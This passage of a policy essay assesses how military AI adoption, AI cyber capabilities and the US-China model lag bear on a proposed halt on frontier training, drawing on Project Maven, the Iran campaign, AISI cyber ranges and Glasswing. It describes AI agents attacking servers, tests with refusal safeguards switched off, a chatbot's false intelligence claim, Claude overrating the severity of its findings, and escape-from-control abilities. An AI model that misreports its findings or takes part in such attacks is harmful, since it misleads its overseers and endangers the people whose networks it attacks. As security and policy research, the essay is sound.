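Even Project Maven, the leading example of decision support, started slowly, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. The Pentagon paid a startup $120,000 for an early demonstration that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared in drone video. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved the project in April 2017. By the end of the year, the project's team, led by Marine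 Colonel Drew Cukor, had installed the software with special operators in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. Later versions sometimes helped, although more than half of their detections were wrong.

Google left Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which puts feeds from many sensors on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the weapons available to strike them. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

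Language models came later. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, a rate that would bring it to about 80,000 by May 2026.

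On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, a formally approved programme with a place in the budget. His memo set a deadline of the end of September, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes as ambitious. Every regional command was already using Maven by then, Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In September the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Feinberg's memo came almost nine years after Work's approval.

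The reported gains are large. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. Emelia Probasco of the research centre CSET studied the 18th Airborne Corps through interviews and a visit to an exercise. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), she reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

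Her account gives several reasons to doubt that AI explains all of that hundredfold saving. Maven also gave artillery staff satellite data that had been hard for them to get, and it replaced a manual chain of requests and approvals with a digital one. Developers worked with the soldiers who used the software to revise it every 90 days, and the officers in charge understood both the technology and the contracting rules. Probasco calls the system "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". The exercises tested all of these changes together, so we can't tell from them how much the AI contributed.

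Cukor told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If his rough figures are right, software that only delivered the data would let each analyst do about 33 times as much analysis (100 ÷ 3) without any AI. A rival could achieve that gain with a much weaker model.

### What AI did in Iran

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026 and stopped on 8 April. Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. First-day counts overstate what any targeting system can do, though, because planners can prepare the list long in advance.

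Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. That is roughly a fifteenth of the 5,000 a day that Maven could reportedly process. Finding targets was apparently no longer the main limit on the campaign, and a better model could not supply more aircraft or bombs. It might still have helped to choose better targets or find moving ones.

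Manson said in an interview with GZERO Media (2026) that the process now moves so fast that the military is becoming less able to verify its decisions. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review named overreliance on Palantir's AI as one of several preventable failures, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Earlier reporting had blamed outdated targeting data, which faster processing does not fix.

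In another case, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely claimed a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The military planned to board the ship and backed out at the last minute (Novak 2026, *'Almost Started a War'*). Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's supporters that it makes targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths after the military introduced Maven doesn't prove that Maven caused it, but the campaign gives no basis for assuming that all 5,000 targets it processed were good ones.

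The United States did not achieve its objectives in its war with Iran, although it was far ahead in AI and almost every other measure of strength. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security starts from this point in *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government was still in place and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz. AI was useful to the American air force, and perhaps significant in particular strikes, but it was clearly not decisive.

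Scharre concludes that cheap drones and AI are narrowing America's military lead. His evidence on drones is strong. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, so shooting down a drone can cost more than 100 times as much as building it. The United States used about half of its Patriots in the war. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000.

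His argument about AI depends more on a forecast. He expects that within months China's armed forces will have models as capable as those used in Iran, and he thinks the advantage will go to whichever military adopts them first. He cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992, which found that the technological gap between the two sides averaged less than three years. Amodei's swordsmen, who are three years behind, would lose so badly only if AI brought far more military progress in three years than the Cold War did, which Amodei expects.

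If Scharre is right that adoption matters more than invention, a government could gain a great deal from existing models during a halt.

### What AI did in Ukraine

In Ukraine, much simpler AI has had a clearer effect. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but terminal guidance lets the drone continue to a target the pilot has already selected. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300. According to a March 2025 CSIS report cited by Steckler, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes were still imprecise. At those rates, an army gets 3.5 to 8 times as many drones to the target from the same number launched.

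People still fly the drones. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and The Fourth Law's chief executive said in January 2026 that reports of drone swarms were "overstated". The AI in a $300 module is far below the capability level that would trigger a halt. Ukraine's gains came from making modest software cheap and installing it in huge numbers, which a ban on frontier training would not affect.

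### How fast adoption can be

Steckler's twelve-year fitness test is a poor guide to how quickly an army changes when it expects to lose a war. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, but now takes as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if a cheap system fails at the front, "we simply stop using it".

The United States can also move quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a contract in the summer of 2025 to build the LUCAS attack drone, and American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. Its designers had reverse-engineered the Iranian Shahed, so the stronger power was copying the weaker one. In 2007, after years of delay, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan a priority, and the military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half.

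In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force "across all components". According to Scharre, a board now meets monthly to waive internal rules that slow adoption, and any office that denies a data request must justify the denial within seven days. The Pentagon has given three million people access to language models, and more than a million have used them.

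A million users could all be using AI to draft emails, so the figure is weak evidence of fighting power. The strategy requires the military to reinvent how it operates, and Horowitz's theory predicts that this kind of change will be the slowest. Steckler also warns that haste can backfire. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%, and soldiers may refuse to rely on systems that nobody has tested properly.

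Software is a more serious problem for the sceptic because it needs no new hardware in the field. About fifteen months passed between Palantir's announcement that it would bring Claude to classified networks and the opening strikes on Iran. Much of the work done in that time need not be repeated for the next model, because the secure computers, data feeds and trained staff are already in place, and Palantir says its software can run models from different companies. A leader tempted to train a successor would therefore already have a platform to run it on. Maven's nine years are a reasonable guide to how long such a platform takes to build, but upgrading one should be much faster.

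*US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, in The Conversation, argues that the ability to use Claude in war rested on decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people, so a country without those foundations could obtain an equally good model and still need years to use it as well. In the earlier formula, this means a large B and a longer American edge. Slow adoption by rivals can therefore protect a leader, even though slow adoption of its own can hold it back.

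### The dispute over Anthropic

Politics can interrupt adoption even when the technology is working. Claude was the only language model powering Maven when the Pentagon and Anthropic began renegotiating their contract. The Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

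On 4 March 2026, five days into the Iran campaign, which had opened with Claude's help, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Vision of Humanity, no American company had received that designation before. The designation required contractors to remove Claude from any product they used in Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Claude within six months. *AI in Iran* (Forecast International, 2026) reports that on 26 March a federal judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from invoking the designation. CSIS describes Anthropic's results in court as mixed.

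A military would gain little from a lead of a few months in models if it spent those months replacing its supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he could not easily switch on other models because classified systems take so much work to integrate. This somewhat weakens Palantir's claim that its software works with any model. However, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, and Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on one vendor. A future dispute with a supplier should therefore cause less delay.

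### Which threshold capabilities would have to wait

The length of the delay depends on what must change before anyone can use a capability, and that varies widely across the standard triggers for a halt.

Armed forces can probably put AI to use fastest in cyber attack, because the operators already work on computers and a new model changes their tools more than their organisation. Planning and intelligence analysis come close behind wherever a platform like Maven exists. A commander may hesitate to trust the output, as the warship captain did in 2024, but a single order can end that hesitation.

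An AI company can automate AI research, using its model to build a better one, without any help from the armed forces. Military bureaucracy would therefore not slow the step that Aschenbrenner fears most. Any weapons that came out of the research would still have to be built and tested, and troops would have to learn to use them. The American missile defence system THAAD, for example, took 16 years from its contract in 1992 to its first deployment in 2008. AI might shorten the design work considerably, and better simulation could replace some of the tests, but someone would still have to manufacture the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale imagines.

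The military value of AI help with weapons of mass destruction is harder to judge. Horowitz's nuclear case suggests that armed forces need little reorganisation to use such weapons, and that even crude ones are powerful. The remaining delay would come from materials, production and delivery, which a state with a weapons programme has already largely dealt with. But the great powers have nuclear arsenals, so another means of mass killing would add less to their strength than to a small state's.

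The abilities that might let an AI escape human control are mostly software skills, which an armed force could in principle use soon. But a general would have good reason to distrust a system if its tests had just triggered a halt by showing that it might escape control.

Autonomous swarms and other robotic forces take the longest to become usable, because they need parts, factories, doctrine and a new career path for their commanders. Claims of decisive advantage rely heavily on such forces, and the evidence on adoption supports scepticism about those claims. That evidence is much less reassuring about cyber attack, where any limit on the advantage has to come mainly from the defenders.

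## Tests and field data on AI cyber attack and defence

Cyber attack is the hardest case for sceptics who doubt that such AI would give a military advantage, because armed forces could adopt a new model for it quickly and models that plausibly cross the halt threshold already exist. OpenAI rates two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on its scale. Whether such a model gives a state an advantage depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending.

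### A race to find the same flaws

Much hacking relies on vulnerabilities, flaws in software that let an intruder do something the owner did not intend. Attackers and defenders search the same code for the same flaws. If a defender finds one first and users install the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides search harder, this can help the attacker at first, because it finds gaps that the defender has missed, and then help the defender, who eventually closes nearly all of them. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability p, the defender independently finds each with probability q, and the defender repairs a share r of what it finds. On average, the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − qr) flaws it can use.

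| Situation | p | q | r | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides search by hand | 10% | 10% | 100% | 9 |
| Both have a fairly good AI | 50% | 50% | 100% | 25 |
| Both have a very good AI | 90% | 90% | 100% | 9 |
| Only the defender has a very good AI | 10% | 90% | 100% | 1 |
| Only the attacker has a very good AI | 90% | 10% | 100% | 81 |
| Both have a very good AI, but few repairs happen | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82 |

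The example allows for three outcomes. If both sides have very good models and repairs are made promptly, defenders have a lasting advantage. If an attacker gets the model first, it has an advantage until defenders catch up. If nobody makes the repairs, attackers have a lasting advantage, however good the defenders' models are. A state benefits from having a model before its rivals only in the second case.

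In real networks, programmers add new flaws with new code, and intruders can often get in without exploiting one. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, and that most got in through basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

### What the models did to a hardened network

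The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

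AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak path for the models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

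*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), but the greater uncertainty is whether the result would hold on other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one.

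The test was easier than a real attack in two respects. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the runs do not show that they could have broken in from the planned starting point. The range also had no defenders watching for alarms or disconnecting infected machines, and an alert security team would have time to notice an intruder that needs 15 hours. But many real organisations have no such team on duty at night, and the model could try again for another $168.

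AISI also switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse harmful requests. Those safeguards are an obstacle for criminals. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. But a government that trained its own model, or could compel a developer to cooperate, would not have to get around the safeguards.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the second ability but weaker evidence about real critical systems. The security company Irregular has tested the older Astra model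 on real systems. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges but none at the hardest level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

The contrast between Sol and Astra is the strongest experimental evidence for a first-mover advantage. A state attacking the Zero Energy network with Sol, the older model, would have failed, while a state using Astra would have succeeded every time. However, no defender had first used Astra to find and repair the network's weaknesses.

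### What happened when defenders had the model first

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of firms early access to Mythos Preview so they could search for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) treats the launch as a natural experiment, in which an outside event determines who gets the treatment.

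Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, compares 13 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco, with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers. Anthropic's terms exclude firms that Chinese or Russian entities control, so none of the Chinese firms could join later, but they did have other AI. In a US government test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the attack goals and GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models, achieved 21%. The study therefore measures how much more useful a frontier model is than a weaker one, which a state deciding whether to defect from a halt would want to know.

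Mosk takes the change in the Glasswing firms' disclosures and subtracts the change in the Chinese firms' disclosures over the same months, October 2025 to September 2026. A disclosure is the public announcement of a flaw, usually together with a fix. This method isolates the effect of Mythos Preview only if the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. Nobody can check that directly, but some evidence supports it. The groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the firms got access, and when Mosk ran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. He also found no sign that China had changed how its firms disclose flaws.

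Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms increased their disclosures by about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month on a base of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The increase is only about 40% when Mosk compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms. That comparison ends in May because Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in June, and the effect was still growing then. The shorter period probably explains some of the difference, but the Chinese firms may also be an imperfect comparison, since they are much smaller and disclose under different rules.

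The increase in discoveries did not slow repairs, at least for the flaws Mosk could follow. In reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% in the Glasswing firms' repair times. Developers of Linux distributions, who package open-source software for users, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws.

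Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms, which weakens what looks like the best result for defenders. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

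The share of disclosed flaws that are exploited can fall simply because firms disclose more flaws. Thirteen firms that each disclose 29 flaws a month disclose about 380 in total, and 6.5 exploited flaws are 1.7% of that. If disclosures rise by 120%, to about 830, the same 6.5 are 0.8%, even though the firms have prevented no attacks. Mosk calls the decline suggestive. His figures are precise enough to rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but attacks could still have risen or fallen somewhat. He expects any drop in attacks to appear later, because attackers developed many of the exploits they used in 2026 before the launch.

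Mosk also found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional disclosed flaws. This is somewhat reassuring, because twice as many disclosures could have caused many more attacks. Attackers learn from each disclosure where a flaw is, and many users install repairs slowly.

But the attackers did not have Mythos Preview either, so the experiment resembles the case in which only the defender has a very good AI. It can't show what would happen if a hostile state had an equally good model, or got one first. The records also include only exploitation that has become public, and an intelligence service using a flaw would try to keep that secret.

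The restriction by country also let American firms remove flaws from their software faster than Chinese firms could, and Mosk compares it to an export control. Some of the benefit still reached China, since anyone there who runs Windows can install Microsoft's fixes. Outside researchers also moved on to code that the model had not been used on. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code found 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' products. Even so, a lead in AI can change the military balance without any attack if it lets one country secure its networks before its rivals secure theirs.

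### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

The security firm VulnCheck reached a much less flattering conclusion about Glasswing. Its researcher Patrick Garrity checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings in November, seven months after the launch, and counted 217 fixed flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the figures behind that number:

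- Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings in total, of which 7,349 were in the ledger.
- The ledger included 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, which left 5,276.
- Of those, Anthropic had reported 4,866 to the software's maintainers with no fix recorded yet, and had still to report 193.
- Maintainers had fixed the remaining 217, which is 0.6% of all the findings and about 4% of the valid ones that had reached a maintainer.

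The gap was also growing. Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger since September and marked only 15 more as fixed.

Mosk and Garrity can both be right because they count different things. Mosk counts published flaws in the products of 13 organisations, whether their own staff or outsiders found them. The ledger tracks what Anthropic found, largely in a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Microsoft could use Mythos Preview to find and repair hundreds of flaws in Windows without adding anything to Garrity's total. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, had more than five times as many patches as usual.

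The word "disclosed" adds to the confusion. In Mosk's study it means that a flaw is public, but in the ledger it means that Anthropic has reported the flaw to a maintainer, as Coopersmith (2026) pointed out on a security mailing list. Mosk's repair times also leave out flaws that have not been both fixed and published, which make up most of the ledger. He acknowledges this, noting that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while his estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

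Neither the findings nor the count of fixes is fully reliable. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool cURL, analysed 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3% of the same findings. The count of 217 fixes may be much too low, because Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in September when the ledger showed only 202.

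The number of people available to check and fix flaws limits how fast they are repaired. Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. The repair rate r in the earlier example therefore seems to be high for large vendors with paid security teams and very low for many open-source projects, whose code the vendors often build into their products. Attackers also have to sort through false alarms, but they need only one working flaw, and a state that kept its findings secret would not have to wait for any maintainer.

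### Attacks in 2026

Attackers have so far used AI mostly against old and neglected weaknesses. The clearest case began on 27 August 2026, when PaperCut, which makes print-management software, published a security advisory. Four days later, an attacker who probably spoke Russian used hundreds of AI agents to attack servers whose owners had not yet installed the fix. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download.

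GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, found that the campaign broke into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The attacker started with an empty workspace and had a first victim just under four hours later. Once the full campaign began, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

The agents took complete control of the network at only 12 of those organisations, about 3%, partly because the attacker had not yet followed up on many of the break-ins. Where the agents followed up successfully, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes. Basic protection also helped, and in at least one case an ordinary web firewall stopped the attack. Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools and universities, and only nine to government or the public sector.

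Defenders also use AI. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and in October developers patched more than a thousand in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credits AI with helping defenders find and fix flaws faster, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

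Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of published flaws rose steeply in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers exploited did not grow from the year before. In September the NCSC had seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. By late November it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026). However, none of the weaknesses was new, and the AI tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach.

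These observations are compatible because attackers can break into many more organisations through the same few flaws, without increasing the number of flaws exploited. Martin reports that Horne warns of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because AI lets attackers exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years.

Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that lets an agent disconnect suspicious machines may shut down its own wards. The argument also applies to armed forces, since a commander would hesitate to let software isolate an air-defence network during a battle.

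None of this required a frontier model. An article in Lawfare concludes that "straightforward, workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore." It bases this on an earlier case in which an attacker with little apparent skill gave Claude vague instructions and let it work out the details. A halt on frontier training would do little to stop such attacks, and a state could carry them out without breaking the halt.

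### From intrusion to military effect

After breaking into a network, an intruder in a military operation still has to reach the particular system that matters, stay there unnoticed, act at the right time and do damage that the enemy can't quickly repair. Russia has tried to do this in Ukraine for over a decade.

In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off the electricity to about 225,000 customers after spending at least six months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers restored the supply within hours by operating the switches by hand. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, Lennart Maschmeyer argues that such limited results reflect a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which improving one tends to weaken the others. The grid attack was fairly controlled but slow to prepare. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did far more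 damage, but it spread well beyond Ukraine and hit Russian companies too.

Russia's best-timed cyber attack came on the morning of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and ruined tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian armed forces used. The Ukrainian official Victor Zhora first described a huge loss of communications. He later said that the network had been a backup to landlines, so the effect was smaller than many people assumed. Starlink satellite terminals also began to arrive within days, giving the Ukrainians another way to communicate.

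Jon Bateman's *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022) finds that destructive attacks were most intense in the first weeks of the war and then fell off sharply. Russia had used up much of the access it had prepared and could not replace it fast enough. In December 2023 Russian hackers did knock out Kyivstar, a mobile operator with 24 million customers, but they had been in its systems since at least May, and the company restored service within about eight days. Ukraine's security service said the attack had little effect on the armed forces.

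*Invisible Digital Front* (2019), by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, compared about 1,800 cyber attacks with more than 26,000 military operations during the fighting in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. It found no statistical evidence that cyber attacks changed what the other side did on the battlefield. Spying may matter more than sabotage, but its effects are harder to measure. In September 2026 GreyNoise recorded nine days of attempts to break into security cameras in Ukraine through a flaw from 2021. Such cameras could help an attacker choose targets or see where missiles land, but GreyNoise could not say whether the attempts were connected to Russian strikes.

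Air gaps are another obstacle, and Fearon relies on them to protect nuclear command, but they can be breached. The Stuxnet malware, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, got into Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz and destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran then replaced. Rebecca Slayton estimates in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the operation very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, though both sides valued the outcome so highly that cost may not have mattered.

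This record is a poor guide to the speed and scale of attacks by a state with GPT-6.2 Astra or its successor. Much of Russia's trouble came from a shortage of skilled labour. Teams of experts needed months to prepare each operation, and they could not break back in as fast as the Ukrainians rebuilt. A model that can compromise a hardened network in 15 hours for $168 might let a state prepare hundreds of targets at once and attack again after each repair.

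It is a better guide to the other obstacles. A model can't stop a power company from working its switches by hand, or an army from using radios and landlines when its satellite link fails. AI may even make attacks harder to control. The PaperCut attacker tried to spare 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but the agents still broke into servers in several of them, including China. Such a mistake is more serious for a government than for a criminal, because a government that meant to disable one radar network but instead shut down an ally's hospitals, or a nuclear-armed state's early-warning system, might start a war it did not want.

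Timing is less of an obstacle than it appears, because attackers can keep access to a network after the flaw that let them in has been fixed. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. They did this with little or no help from AI. A state that had a better model for six months could use it to break into a rival's networks and keep its access until a crisis. But the rival might find the intrusion first, and would soon have better tools for looking.

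### Which outcome the data favour

The best-supported outcome is a lasting advantage for attackers against poorly maintained systems. The PaperCut campaign, the NCSC's observations and the thousands of unfixed findings in Anthropic's ledger are all consistent with this. Attackers can get this advantage from models that are already free to download, so it gives a state little reason to break a halt.

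Armed forces may have a larger number of poorly maintained systems than one would expect from their budgets. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. In one case, a two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. A ship or aircraft may stay in service for 30 years and is harder to update than a web browser.

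For widely used software from large vendors, the evidence modestly favours defenders. They found many more flaws without taking longer to fix them, and the number of flaws that attackers exploited stayed level. But these defenders had a better model than the attackers, so their advantage may not last once attackers have equally good models. Six months of data is too little to tell whether it will.

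The case for a temporary window rests on Zero Energy and on the gap between Sol and Astra. No public record shows a state exploiting such a window, although a state that had done so would have kept it secret. A window could help a holder that already had forces ready to move, a risk that Fearon concedes in conventional war. But Russia's experience with satellite modems suggests that even a well-timed attack may achieve less than planners hope. The tests and field data do not come close to showing a decisive advantage.

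A halt would probably narrow the window over time. Defenders could keep searching their software with the best existing models and working through the backlog of repairs, while attackers could not get a more capable one. This would help most where someone pays for the repairs. A successor model could undo some of this work. Astra succeeded every time against a network that defeated Sol, and a later model may find flaws that Astra misses. A leader that defected from the halt to strengthen its cyber forces would be trying to open a new window, which its rivals could close by repairing their systems or obtaining a comparable model.

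## How long a lead in AI lasts

How soon a rival could match a defector's new model depends largely on the catch-up lag, the time one country takes to reach a capability after another has reached it. By most careful estimates in 2026, the best Chinese models were four to nine months behind the best American ones, though a few analysts thought the lag had almost disappeared.

### Measured lags in 2026

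The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and rated it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report imply a lag of only two months.

The research organisation Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It also compares closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. It found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind between January and May 2026. The two comparisons measure much the same thing, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and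 the leading American ones are closed.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in a test of front-end coding. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China lagged by six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Broader comparisons still put K3 behind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind and guessed six. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. These estimates do not support Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that China had caught up, as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports.

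Cyber skill matters more to an armed force than front-end coding. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the leading models on most of its tests, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leaders. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step test called The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed to turn any of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full control of the program, which the best models did for about 20 of them. But it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The lag is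 therefore about three months if a single success is enough, and longer if an attacker needs a model that succeeds reliably.

All these figures predate GPT-6 Astra. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

### How a test score becomes a number of months

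CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, rescales the abilities, and plots them against release dates. The lag is the horizontal distance between the trend lines for American and Chinese models. On this scale GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3).

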